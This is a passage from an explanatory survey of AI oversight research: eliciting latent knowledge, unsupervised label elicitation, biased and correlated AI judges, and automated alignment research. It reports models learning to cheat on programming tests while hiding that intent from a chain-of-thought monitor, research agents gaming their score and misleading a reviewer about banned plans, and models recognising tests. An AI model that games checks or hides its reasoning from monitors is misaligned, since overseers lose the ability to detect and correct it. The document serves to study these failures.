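The training data contains only cases like those in the top two rows, where the reporters give the same answers and so earn the same scores. Their answers differ only when the person is wrong, which is when she most needs an honest answer. If she labelled some of the faked videos "Yes", matters would be worse, because the human simulator would then fit the data better than the direct translator.

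The same thing could happen with reports from coding agents. A model trained on short sessions might learn to flag reports that are misleading, or reports that an engineer would judge to be misleading. The two standards give the same results until an agent hides a disabled test where the engineer wouldn't notice it.

This argument shows that the labels can't determine which reporter the developers get, but it doesn't show that they will get the wrong one. Christiano, Cotra and Xu find it plausible that direct translation is the most natural thing for a model to learn, since the predictor has already done the inference. But they want methods that succeed even in the worst case, so they reject any method with one plausible failure. A developer with a lower standard might accept evidence that training rarely produces the human simulator.

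Extra cameras would help for a while, but a more capable system might find plans that fool all of them. A proposal in *ELK prize results* starts from two worlds with identical videos, one where the diamond is safe and one where it has been stolen. A human simulator has to answer the same way in both, so the proposal rewards reporters whose answers respond to what is really happening. But a reporter could also pass such a test by responding to some other difference between the worlds.

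### Letting the model supply the labels

If human labels can teach a model to imitate human mistakes, developers could try doing without them. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced internal coherence maximisation (ICM), which searches for the set of labels that fit together best according to the model. The method starts with a model that has had only its initial training on text, and gives each possible set of labels D a score:

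U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

P(D) measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others. It is the sum of the log probabilities the model gives the labels. If the model gives each of four labels a probability of 90%, P(D) is 4 × ln 0.9, or about −0.42. If it gives each one 50%, no better than a guess, P(D) is about −2.77. I(D) counts contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same sum as correct. Without I(D), the search could label everything "true", which would make every label easy to predict. α sets the relative weight of the two terms.

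Trying every combination of labels would take far too long, so ICM builds up the set gradually:

1. It labels a few examples at random, typically eight, and fixes any contradictions.
2. It picks another example and gives it the label that the model finds most likely in view of the rest. It can also pick an example it has already labelled, which allows it to correct earlier mistakes.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, it tries the consistent combinations and keeps the one with the highest score.
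4. If the change raises the total score, ICM accepts it. If the change lowers the score by d, ICM accepts it with probability e^(−d/T), where T falls as the search goes on. A drop of 1 has a 90% chance of acceptance when T is 10 and a 37% chance when T is 1.

Developers then fine-tune the model on the finished labels, or put them in its prompt as examples. Wen, Ankner and colleagues compared the results with those from ground-truth or human labels.

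| Task | Accuracy with ICM | Accuracy with other labels |
|---|---|---|
| Is this mathematical solution correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% (ground truth) |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 90.9% | 92.0% (ground truth) |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% (human labels) |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% (ground truth) |

The blog task comes closest to supervising a superhuman system, because people are bad at the task. Five annotators were right only 60% of the time, so their labels would have been poor training data.

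The researchers also used a version of ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The method labelled which answer in each of 5,000 pairs was "more helpful, harmless, and honest", and a reward model trained on those labels scored answers during reinforcement learning. The assistant did as well on average as one trained with production-quality human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. The result is impressive, but the evaluation scores came from another Anthropic reward model, and the researchers didn't report honesty separately.

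ICM can only find a concept that is salient to the model, meaning one that it readily connects with the task. Wen, Ankner and colleagues showed this by inventing a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. They asked the model only which poem was better, and ICM did no better than guessing. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reaches a related conclusion in theory, that such methods succeed when the model's initial expectations already approximate the data well.

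Models have learned some concept of honesty. But if only false statements count as dishonest under that concept, ICM would label the misleading description of the investment fund as honest. The labels would still agree with one another, so the score would not reveal the problem.

### Harder tests

Two studies from 2026 suggest that the early results were partly due to easy test conditions. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, found that much simpler methods also came close to ground truth on two of the same tasks. One was to ask the model for labels, remove the contradictions and fine-tune it on what remained. With over ten times as much training data, fine-tuning on ground truth gained about 10 percentage points, but most of the simple methods gained nothing or fell to near chance.

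They also had trouble reproducing ICM. In one run on the task about helpful and harmless replies, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search finished. On the task about misconceptions, the rule for spotting contradictions may have revealed some answers, because it required several false answers to a question to be labelled either all true or all false. Recognising one as false therefore determined the labels for the rest.

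*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which truth wasn't the most noticeable difference between examples. In one, the model had to choose between two solutions to a math problem, and the prompt said that a character agreed with a randomly chosen one. Most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. In another, the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, but nearly all the methods sorted them by political leaning instead.

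They tried two other complications:

- **Rare failures:** The methods had to tell malicious computer commands from safe ones after training on commands that were all or nearly all safe. The researchers measured how often a method ranked a malicious example as more suspicious than a safe one, where 0.5 is guessing. No method that learned from those commands scored above 0.75. A probe, which is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, reached 0.87 on the larger model after training only on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. On a smaller model it scored 0.67.
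- **Questions without an answer:** When the researchers mixed political opinions with the mathematical solutions, the methods were about as confident about the opinions as about the mathematics.

The overconfidence would be a problem for fuzzy questions about honesty. Careful judges disagree about whether the agent that listed an untested dashboard link as "verified" was being honest, so a developer would want a low-confidence verdict on that case.

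Combining several methods, or adding labelled easy examples, helped only partly. However, Canavan and colleagues tested prompts and probes, and didn't fine-tune any models. They replaced ICM with a method that needs less compute and left out weak-to-strong training. Their results show that simpler, related methods are fragile, but ICM and weak-to-strong training still need the same tests.

### Checking answers that nobody has

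Researchers need ground truth for the hard cases to calculate PGR, because they measure both the student and the ceiling against it. When developers lack those answers for a real task, and so can't train on them, they can't calculate the PGR either. A student that has learned the wrong goal may then look just like one that has learned the right one. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could go unnoticed until they cause serious harm.

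In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) prove a version of this for simple linear models. They describe two worlds in which a developer would see the same unlabelled data, supervisors and students. In one world, learning from a certain supervisor gives the student an average squared error of 4.25, worse than the supervisor's 3.25. In the other, the student's error is 8.25, better than the supervisor's 11.25. Because the developer can't observe any difference between the worlds, any rule for deciding whether the training helped must be wrong at least half the time in one of them.

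The same paper gives the most encouraging reply, that a limited number of correct labels can resolve the uncertainty. When a developer is choosing among supervisors, the number of labels she needs depends on how many supervisors there are and how they differ, and doesn't grow with the student's complexity. She needs only enough labels to check the student, not to train it. The proof covers linear models, so it gives a reason to try this with language models but doesn't guarantee that it will work.

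Developers could pay experts to label a random sample of the hard cases and hide those labels from the supervisor, the student and anyone adjusting the method. For coding agents, engineers might spend several days on each of 200 long sessions. If the student agreed with the engineers on 90% of the sessions, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points. But if one session in 500 contained a serious deception, the sample would have a 67% chance of including none, so developers would also need to plant some.

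The labels must also stay hidden from the people developing the method. Burns and colleagues checked their students against ground truth many times during development, so they set aside GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks to test whether their methods worked on a new model and new tasks. This precaution matters because good results in development may not carry over to other settings. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that AI agents optimising PGR on small models reached 0.97, but one of the agents' best methods gave no clear improvement in Anthropic's production training.

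Burns and colleagues also suggest looking for signs of good generalisation that can be checked without knowing the correct answers, such as whether the student's answers are consistent with one another. Inconsistent answers mean the student has made a mistake, but a student that answers consistently may still be a human simulator, since a person's false belief about the diamond can be consistent with everything she saw.

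Wen, Ankner and colleagues accept that people would still have to check how the model interprets a principle, and suggest using critics and similar aids to help. Generalisation therefore complements better judging more than it replaces it. If critics or debate let people label harder cases reliably, the model doesn't have to generalise as far, and developers can test it on cases closer to the ones they care about.

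Experts can only label cases they can judge. Among those cases, developers could train a model on the easiest and measure how its accuracy changes as the cases get harder. A steady decline would be a good reason not to trust the model on cases experts can't check. Stable accuracy would be more reassuring, but a model that simulates the experts would also score well on every case they get right.

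## What goes wrong when AI systems evaluate themselves?

Experts can label only so many cases, so developers leave much of the everyday checking to AI judges. The judge is often the same system that did the work, or a close relation of it. People use "self-evaluation" for four different arrangements:

- **A model grades its own output.** A coding agent finishes a task and then, in the same session, says whether its report was accurate.
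- **A copy grades it.** A fresh copy of the model reads the report and the session log without having done the work.
- **A different model grades it.** The judge has had different training, often at another company.
- **A model helps judge its successor.** Developers use their current model to score or audit the next one.

If the agent thought that two disabled tests didn't matter because it misread the customer's request, it will probably still think so when it grades its own report. A fresh copy won't be biased by having written the report, but it may misread the request in the same way, and so may a different model that learned from similar text. An older, less capable model may not understand the agent's work at all.

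### Favouring its own answers

An AI judge shows self-preference if it scores its own outputs above others that people consider equally good. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles, then asked fresh copies of each model which summaries were better. All three tended to favour their own. GPT-4 also picked out its own summaries 73.5% of the time. When the researchers trained models to recognise their own summaries better, the models favoured them more strongly.

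Panickssery and colleagues suspected that models prefer their own summaries because they recognize them, but they couldn't prove it. In one test they labelled each summary with its source and then swapped the labels. On one set of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to preferring the summary labelled as their own. On the other, the swap had no clear effect.

A model might also prefer its own answer because that answer is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) separated this from bias and found that much of the self-preference in capable models was justified. Stronger models made fewer mistakes, but when they were wrong, they favoured their own answer more than weaker models did.

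Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, pointed out a further problem. A judge that got a question wrong may be unable to tell which of two answers is right, and will then often vote for a wrong one whoever wrote it. They tested for this as follows:

1. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a rival model's.
2. They measured how likely the judge was to vote for its own answer.
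3. They replaced that answer with an equally unsuccessful one from another model and measured again.
4. They counted only the difference as self-preference.

Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own answers with an average probability of 54.1% on mathematics problems it had got wrong, 20 percentage points higher than for other models' wrong answers. Llama-3.2-3B voted for its own wrong answers 30.6% of the time, but voted for other models' wrong answers slightly more often. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained after correcting for votes for other models' wrong answers, though some of the larger models still clearly favored their own.

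This is reassuring about favouritism, but much less so about self-grading. A judge may still approve its own faulty answer because it can't see the fault. The result mainly changes which remedy to use, since a second judge of similar ability would probably struggle just as much with the same question.

Precise criteria don't solve the problem either. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked models whether programs would pass particular tests, then ran the programs to check the answers. GPT-5 was right 97% of the time overall. But when programs failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to have predicted a pass for its own programs as for an unrelated model's. Favouritism may be part of the reason, but a simpler explanation is that a model that misunderstood the problem while writing the program misunderstands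 it again while grading.

GPT-5 rated itself about 4 points higher than a panel of judges did on medical conversations, where the criteria were more subjective. Self-preference was stronger on criteria about communication than on criteria about accuracy. This suggests that self-preference could be a problem for goals such as "do not leave the user with a false impression", which are largely about communication.

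Having another model from the same family judge a model's answers is not much of a safeguard. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) collected 9,312 verdicts from four families of open models, with no model judging its own answers. A family's answers got 6.7 percentage points more support from the judge in that family than from the other judges. Controlling for which answers people preferred hardly changed this gap, but controlling for how predictable the judge found each answer shrank it by 61%, so judges may partly be rewarding text that sounds like their own.

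The judges' sensitivity to answer order was a worse fault than their bias toward answers from their own model family. When Awuni and colleagues reversed the order of the two answers, the verdict changed in 55.4% of the pairs.

### When judges share mistakes

Developers often add a second judge in the hope that it will catch what the first one misses. How much it helps depends on correlated errors, which are mistakes that several judges share. Suppose each of two judges misses 10% of faults. If their errors are independent, both miss a fault 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. If each judge misses a fraction p and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the formula is:

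P(both miss) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

With ρ = 0.6, this gives 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 0.064, or 6.4%. The second judge reduces missed faults by about a third instead of the expected factor of ten.

A correlation of 0.6 is at the high end of what researchers have measured. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlations between pairs of judges ranged from 0.16 to 0.60 and averaged 0.39. At that average, if two judges each missed 10% of faults, 4.5% of all faults would get past both.

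The same paper converts the correlation ρ into a number of "effective" judges, which for k judges is k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ). Nine judges with ρ = 0.39 are therefore equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges of the same kind would hardly help, because at this correlation the number cannot exceed 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the roughly 1,000 questions, while independent errors would have produced less than one such case.

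*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found somewhat more independence in a different set of ten judges, but even a unanimous verdict from all ten carried only as much evidence as 3.5 independent votes. Changing the model family, the prompt style or the random seed used in training didn't get rid of the shared errors.

A panel can also do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting gives no way to identify which one. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

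The problem of shared errors seems to grow as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company agreed on more wrong answers, as did accurate models from different companies.

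Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion using a measure that removes the agreement expected from accuracy alone. As a simplified example, suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 65.3% of questions, with both right on 64% and both choosing the same wrong option on 1.3%. If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is (80 − 65.3) / (100 − 65.3), or about 0.42. A score of 0 means they agree no more often than expected by chance, and 1 means they always agree.

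Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one with models from other developers in its group. More capable models made more similar mistakes. The researchers don't know why, although harder questions explained little of the trend. The models are now old and the questions were all multiple choice, so the trend may not hold for current systems or for open-ended work such as judging an agent's report. If it does, AI judges will become less independent of the models they judge as people rely on them more.

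They also had nine models judge written answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked a smaller Qwen model's answers as right 71% of the time and those of the larger Llama-3.1-70B 67% of the time. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. All nine judges tended to give higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

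### Judging a successor

A model that judges its successor has an extra disadvantage, because the successor may be right where the judge is wrong. Kim and colleagues studied the simplest kind of judge, which marks an answer correct if it matches its own. These judges overrated less accurate models, because they accepted any wrong answer that matched their own. They underrated more accurate models, because they rejected correct answers to questions they had got wrong themselves.

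In this example, a developer uses a current model that is right 80% of the time to help choose between two candidate successors. The figures are invented, and the numbers in each column are out of 100 questions.

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate and judge both right | 78 | 76 |
| Only the candidate right | 12 | 6 |
| Only the judge right | 2 | 4 |
| Both wrong, with the same answer | 5 | 12 |
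| Both wrong, with different answers | 3 | 2 |
| **True accuracy** | **90%** | **82%** |
| **Score from the judge** | **83%** | **88%** |

The judge prefers B, the less accurate candidate, because B shares more of the judge's mistakes. If the developer also trained on these scores, the successor would learn to repeat those mistakes. A better judge would read the reasoning behind an answer and might accept a correct answer that it couldn't have found itself.

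Some support for this concern comes from weak-to-strong experiments, in which a small model labels data for a larger one. Goel and colleagues repeated these experiments with 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks, and the larger model improved more when its mistakes differed from its supervisor's. A model may therefore improve less under a predecessor from the same company, trained on much of the same data, than under a less similar model of equal accuracy.

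### Learning to please the judge

Once developers use the judge's scores as rewards, and not only as measurements, its mistakes affect what the model learns. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of answering a hard question correctly, and the judge approves every right answer but also 10% of wrong ones. The model then produces a wrong answer that the judge approves in 0.95 × 0.10 = 9.5% of attempts, so about two thirds of the answers that earn a reward are wrong.

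Requiring approval from two independent judges would reduce that share to 16%, but if their errors had a correlation of 0.6, it would still be 55%. Both figures assume the model has not yet learned anything about the judges. Training then makes the kinds of wrong answer they approve more common, as in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, where a model without an opponent learned to insert text resembling the judge's verdict.

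Developers can also have a judge read the model's chain of thought, which may reveal a plan to cheat on a programming test. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, studied an OpenAI reasoning model that had learned to cheat on such tests. A weaker model caught far more of the cheating when it could read this reasoning than when it could see only the actions.

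Baker and colleagues then penalised the model during training whenever the monitor flagged its reasoning. This stopped some of the cheating, but under strong pressure the model learned to keep cheating without mentioning it, and the monitor became much less useful. The model could avoid the penalty either by behaving well or by cheating without stating its intention in its reasoning, but only cheating also earned the reward for passing the test.

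Some researchers recommend that developers avoid putting strong training pressure on the chain of thought, even if this means giving up some improvement in behaviour. If a monitor is used only to investigate, the model has less incentive to hide things from it. Confessions are meant to avoid the same problem, because the model is never punished for what it admits.

### Where checking is easier than producing

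Self-evaluation, like recursive reward modelling, works best when judging an answer is easier than producing it. A mathematical proof can be hard to check, but another reader can at least examine a claimed error in it.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, used this to train a model at the Chinese company DeepSeek to write and check proofs. When they asked a model to write a proof and grade it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier could easily find flaws. They dealt with this in stages:

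1. Experts graded proofs written by models. A complete proof got 1, a proof with minor errors got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed proof got 0.
2. The researchers trained a verifier to describe the faults in a proof and predict the expert's grade.
3. A verifier could predict the right grade while inventing the faults, so they trained another model to check whether the faults it reported were real.
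4. They rewarded a proof-writing model according to the verifier's grade. The model also had to assess its own proof, and that assessment counted for 24% of the reward.
5. As the proofs got harder to grade, they ran the verifier many times on each one and had models check the reported faults. In the last rounds of training this replaced expert labels.

Rewarding accurate self-assessment gives the model an incentive to report its failures. Suppose the verifier gives a proof a score of 0. The model receives no reward if its self-assessment rates the proof as perfect, and 0.24 if it accurately describes the flaws. A model that finds a flaw while assessing its proof can get a higher reward by fixing it, because a correct proof with an accurate assessment receives 1.

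The finished system reached gold-medal standard on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition when it had plenty of computing time to check and revise its proofs. This is strong evidence that a model can improve by grading itself, but the grading started from expert labels and included an extra check on the grader. Like any panel of copies, the system still treats a flawed proof as correct if every run of the verifier misses the flaw.

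Much of this advantage may disappear on fuzzy tasks. One real gap shows that a proof is incomplete, and mathematicians nearly always agree on it once they see it. But with the investment fund, deciding whether leaving out the risks is misleading may be no easier than writing a fair description.

An Anthropic researcher reports in *Alignment is not solved* that the company spent much of its scalable oversight effort in 2025 on hard fuzzy tasks but made little progress. The team's best guess is that the fuzzy tasks it had labels for don't benefit from reasoning. If that is right, letting a judge think longer won't help much on those tasks. Evidence on whether reasoning reduces self-preference is mixed. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* found that reasoning before the verdict reduced harmful self-preference, but Roytburg and colleagues found that the benefit was inconsistent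 after their correction and that reasoning sometimes made Qwen models worse.

### What the laboratories do

Anthropic's main measure of how well its models behave is an automated audit. *Alignment is not solved* describes an auditing agent that receives a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to get the target model to misbehave. A separate judge model then grades the conversation. Petri, a tool that Anthropic released as open source in 2025, lets outside researchers run such audits.

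Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, behaved much better by this measure than the Claude models of six months earlier. The author calls the method the best available but also "very imperfect". Using a judge separate from the target removes only the most direct kind of self-evaluation, because a judge from the same model family may share the target's standard for misbehaviour.

A model may also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic removed a training dataset after finding that it made Opus 4.5 much more likely to notice tests. The final model noticed tests less often and also misbehaved less. If it had been behaving well only because it recognised tests, we would expect it to misbehave more after the change. The author concludes that test recognition had some effect but explained little of the improvement, and says he can't speak for other companies' models.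 Other parts of the training may also have changed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of recognising tests.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, and noted that its own models had made the ratings. A small bias towards Claude wouldn't explain such a large rise. But if the models misjudge what it means to lead a piece of work, asking them again each month would repeat the mistake. Having people outside the project rate a sample would help show how far the 26% can be trusted.

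OpenAI has said that graders do not see the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its 2026 flagship model, during training. This follows the advice of Baker and colleagues. The company has also said that the model's reasoning became harder to monitor. If both statements are right, hiding the reasoning from graders isn't enough to keep it informative, and OpenAI can't rely on the chain of thought as much as it could before.

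### Remedies

The most useful remedy, and the most expensive, is to have people label a sample of cases and test the judges on it. The test should measure how often judges fail together as well as how often each one fails. Suppose developers plant 200 known faults, and two judges each miss about 20. If their errors were independent, they would both miss about 2 of the faults. With a correlation of 0.6, they would both miss about 13, a difference large enough to detect.

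People's labels are a less reliable reference on fuzzy questions. In Awuni and colleagues' study, the two human annotators whose labels they used agreed on only 266 of 400 comparisons. Developers can at least avoid making the evidence look stronger than it is. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* analyzed panels of 100 pairs of answers in two ways. Treating every judge's vote as independent gave a statistically significant result in 79% of panels, while counting each pair of answers once did so in 52%.

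Using judges from unrelated model families helps, but the judges also need to be accurate. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel of judges from five families showed less self-preference than its members did individually, though it still showed some. Most of the improvement came from including accurate judges, and a smaller part came from the variety of families. A developer with one excellent judge therefore shouldn't add four mediocre ones that could outvote it.

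Developers should also keep some judges, monitors and scenarios out of training, as Cundy and Gleave advise for lie detection. These held-out checks become less reliable if developers keep adjusting the training until scores on them improve, and they fail if the model can tell a test from ordinary use.

Outside evaluators can keep tests hidden from the developer too, and they have less to gain from a good result. But if they use the same judge models, they will miss the same faults. They can add different scenarios and their own human labels, and with enough access they can find problems that the developer's audits weren't designed to look for.

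A judge can also refer cases to another judge when it is unsure. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *JEV-as-a-Judge* with JEV, a cheap commercial judge that returns a probability for each possible verdict and no explanation. They accepted JEV's verdict if its confidence was at least 90% and otherwise asked GPT-6 Astra. On 1,610 pairs of answers, JEV's confidence fell below that threshold for 31.5%. The combination was right 93.4% of the time, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 Astra alone, and cost 41% as much.

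The right threshold depends on the task. In a later test on 570 harder pairs, Li and colleagues set the threshold using 100 labelled examples of each kind of task. The combination passed on 74% of the pairs, matched GPT-6 Astra's accuracy exactly, and cut the cost by only a quarter.

Deferral depends on the judge being unsure when it is wrong. JEV was more often confidently wrong when the worse answer was the more elaborate one. On general prose with no source to check against, the judges were hardly better than chance at spotting invented facts, and no confidence threshold for deferral would have helped. JEV agreed with human labels 53.5% of the time, with an average confidence of 91%, and GPT-5.4 agreed 56% of the time, with an average confidence of 96%.

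Passing a case to a stronger model also can't correct a mistake that both models make. On the 2,332 items where JEV was completely confident, it disagreed with the answer key about 50 times, and GPT-6 Astra gave a different verdict from JEV on only two of those items. Some of the disagreements with the key probably came from errors in the key, because a human review of part of the data found many wrong labels. To find out which, people would have to check some of the confident verdicts too.

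## How does this differ from handing alignment research to AI?

The methods described so far use AI to apply a standard that people have chosen. Some AI companies also want AI agents to do alignment research, which means proposing experiments, running them and interpreting the results. Researchers call this automated alignment research, and the amount of work delegated to AI can vary widely.

| Arrangement | Who sets the target | Who checks | How an error would surface |
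|---|---|---|---|
| **Assisted judging:** AI helps people judge outputs against a goal they set | People, through principles, examples and verdicts | A person, with help from critics, debaters or AI judges | Experts recheck a sample of cases and disagree with the verdicts |
| **Method search:** AI looks for methods that raise a score people chose | People, when they choose the score | The score, hidden tests, and people who inspect the winning methods | A method does badly on a hidden test or a different model |
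| **Delegated research:** AI sets directions, chooses measures and judges safety | Mostly AI, within broad aims that people approve | Mostly AI, with people reading the conclusions | Possibly only when a released model causes harm |

Suppose a developer wants coding agents to report their work honestly. In assisted judging, an AI critic points out that an agent disabled two tests, and a person decides whether the report was misleading. In method search, the developer picks a set of labelled reports as a test, and AI agents try hundreds of training methods to see which scores best. In delegated research, AI agents decide how to measure honesty, carry out the studies, and conclude in a written assessment that the next model is honest enough to release.

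### Why the arrangements overlap

Delegating research safely requires much of the same oversight as judging ordinary work. If an agent reports that ten experiments show a new model to be honest, someone has to decide whether the report is misleading. An engineer faces the same question when a coding agent says that all 40 tests pass, but the research report involves much more evidence, and its reader is deciding whether to release a model. If critics and debate can't help the engineer judge the coding report, they are unlikely to help with the research report.

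Automated research might also improve oversight. In one of Anthropic's experiments, AI agents looked for better ways to train a strong model on a weak model's labels. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) suggests using such methods to train agents to evaluate fuzzier work, such as planning a research project. Those agents would probably inherit any unnoticed flaw in the methods.

A team can also move towards delegation without deciding to. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic and the first author of the 2018 proposal for recursive reward modelling, writes in *Alignment is not solved* that during 2025 Claude came to write almost all of his team's research code and do most of its reading of transcripts. A person who relies on Claude's reading of a thousand transcripts still makes the final decision, but she bases it on what Claude selected for her to see.

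### Nine agents and one score

The experiment with weak labels is a clear case of method search. Anthropic gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a workspace, a forum for sharing findings, and a server that returned the performance gap recovered (PGR) by any method they submitted. The weak supervisor was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a Qwen model with 4 billion.

Two human researchers spent seven days adjusting four of the most promising published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on chat data. The agents then worked for five days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

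Anthropic tested whether the agents' two best methods worked on data they hadn't used in the search. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about double the human baseline. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at code. The best method produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system.

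That trial tested one idea with a simple scoring method, so it is weak evidence that such methods fail on large models. But Anthropic also says the agents tended to exploit features of the particular models and data they had. Optimising a score on one pair of models naturally leads to this, and the company suggests letting agents test their ideas on several kinds of data during the search.

The agents also tried to game the score. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it skipped the weak supervisor and told the strong model to choose that answer. This could raise the PGR without revealing anything about how to learn from a weak supervisor, which was the purpose of the experiment. On a task that involved predicting whether code was correct, an agent ran the code against some tests and read off the result. Anthropic detected and disqualified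 these entries.

People contributed more to this result than the comparison of 0.97 with 0.23 suggests. They chose the measure, held the correct answers, and recognised which methods defeated the purpose of the score. They also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point. Without these starting points, the agents quickly settled on similar ideas and reached only about three times the human baseline. Quite light guidance worked best, and prescribing a detailed workflow badly hurt the agents' progress.

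Anthropic says it picked a problem unusually well suited to automation and doesn't claim that its models are general-purpose alignment scientists. It says that as ideas become easier to generate, evaluating them could become the bottleneck in alignment research.

### Ten failures with existing tests

In August 2026, a second study extended method search to ten kinds of misbehaviour that researchers already had tests for. Its first version had the title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The current version is Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, and the new title is a better description of the result. For each failure, the study worked like this:

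1. Four AI agents surveyed published research on the failure.
2. Five more agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, each proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any result.
3. A monitor read the code and rejected any method that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model.
4. The agent trained a small open model for about 30 minutes.
5. A separate program scored the model on three to five sets of tests. The agents shared their results and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

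Chen and colleagues scored a method on each test by the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result. They combined the scores with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven progress. A method that closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three tests gets 43%, although the ordinary average is 63%. A method that makes no progress on one test gets 0.

Four of the ten failures concern honesty in a broad sense. The table uses the results in the first version.

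| Failure | What the tests penalise | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | Stating something the model knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a given source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently instead of signalling ignorance | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's stated belief | 26% |

None of these descriptions covers misleading people with true statements. A model that describes an investment fund's returns but omits its risks could do well on all four. The agents can only improve what the tests measure, so people still have to notice what is missing and build a test for it.

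The improvements carried over to tests the agents hadn't seen. For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a hidden benchmark. The methods also helped on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in almost all conversations run with Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool. Some hidden tests closely resembled the visible ones. The hidden test for power seeking, for example, used unseen games from the same collection. Petri is a harder test because an AI auditor invents the scenarios, although its auditor and judge were both Claude Sonnet 4.6.

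### Comparing the agents with people

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety to propose methods. Each had up to eight hours, and together they produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

The researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing how they performed, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. With that many attempts, some will score well partly by luck. The paper acknowledges both points and doesn't treat the result as a direct comparison.

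The agents' lead looks even larger in the summary, where Anthropic reports that they closed 85% of the gap on deception and human researchers closed 20%. The agents' figure is an average of their final results over several runs, while the human figure is an average of all the human proposals. In Anthropic's comparison of the best methods on each side, Claude's did 20% better.

Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results, but they still used human research, since every run began with a survey of the literature. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on one published technique. Without the survey, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap there instead of 29.4%, though the researchers tested this only once.

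### What the checks missed

The study was meant to exclude methods that made models less capable, so it rejected a method if a model's score on general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions fell clearly below the original, allowing for sampling error. But scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, according to an appendix. The test had only 200 prompts, so the check could reliably detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points.

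Any single drop could have been chance, but drops in ten out of ten cases probably weren't. The abstract described the methods as "preserving general capability" in the first version and as "largely preserving" it in the current one. Here the error surfaced because people published the individual results and someone could look at them together.

A monitor also searched the records of all 1,601 methods for cheating and found it in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to get a higher score by luck. Ten used training data that imitated the format of the tests, and in eight an agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a banned plan. Some cases fell into more than one group. Only one of the 39 ranked among the top three methods for the failure it targeted, and none became a reported result.

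The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor found. Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed each case, and the agents ran on the same model, so the checker and the agents might share some blind spots. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic because the model's intentions to misbehave still tend to appear in its reasoning, but warns that this may not be true of future models.

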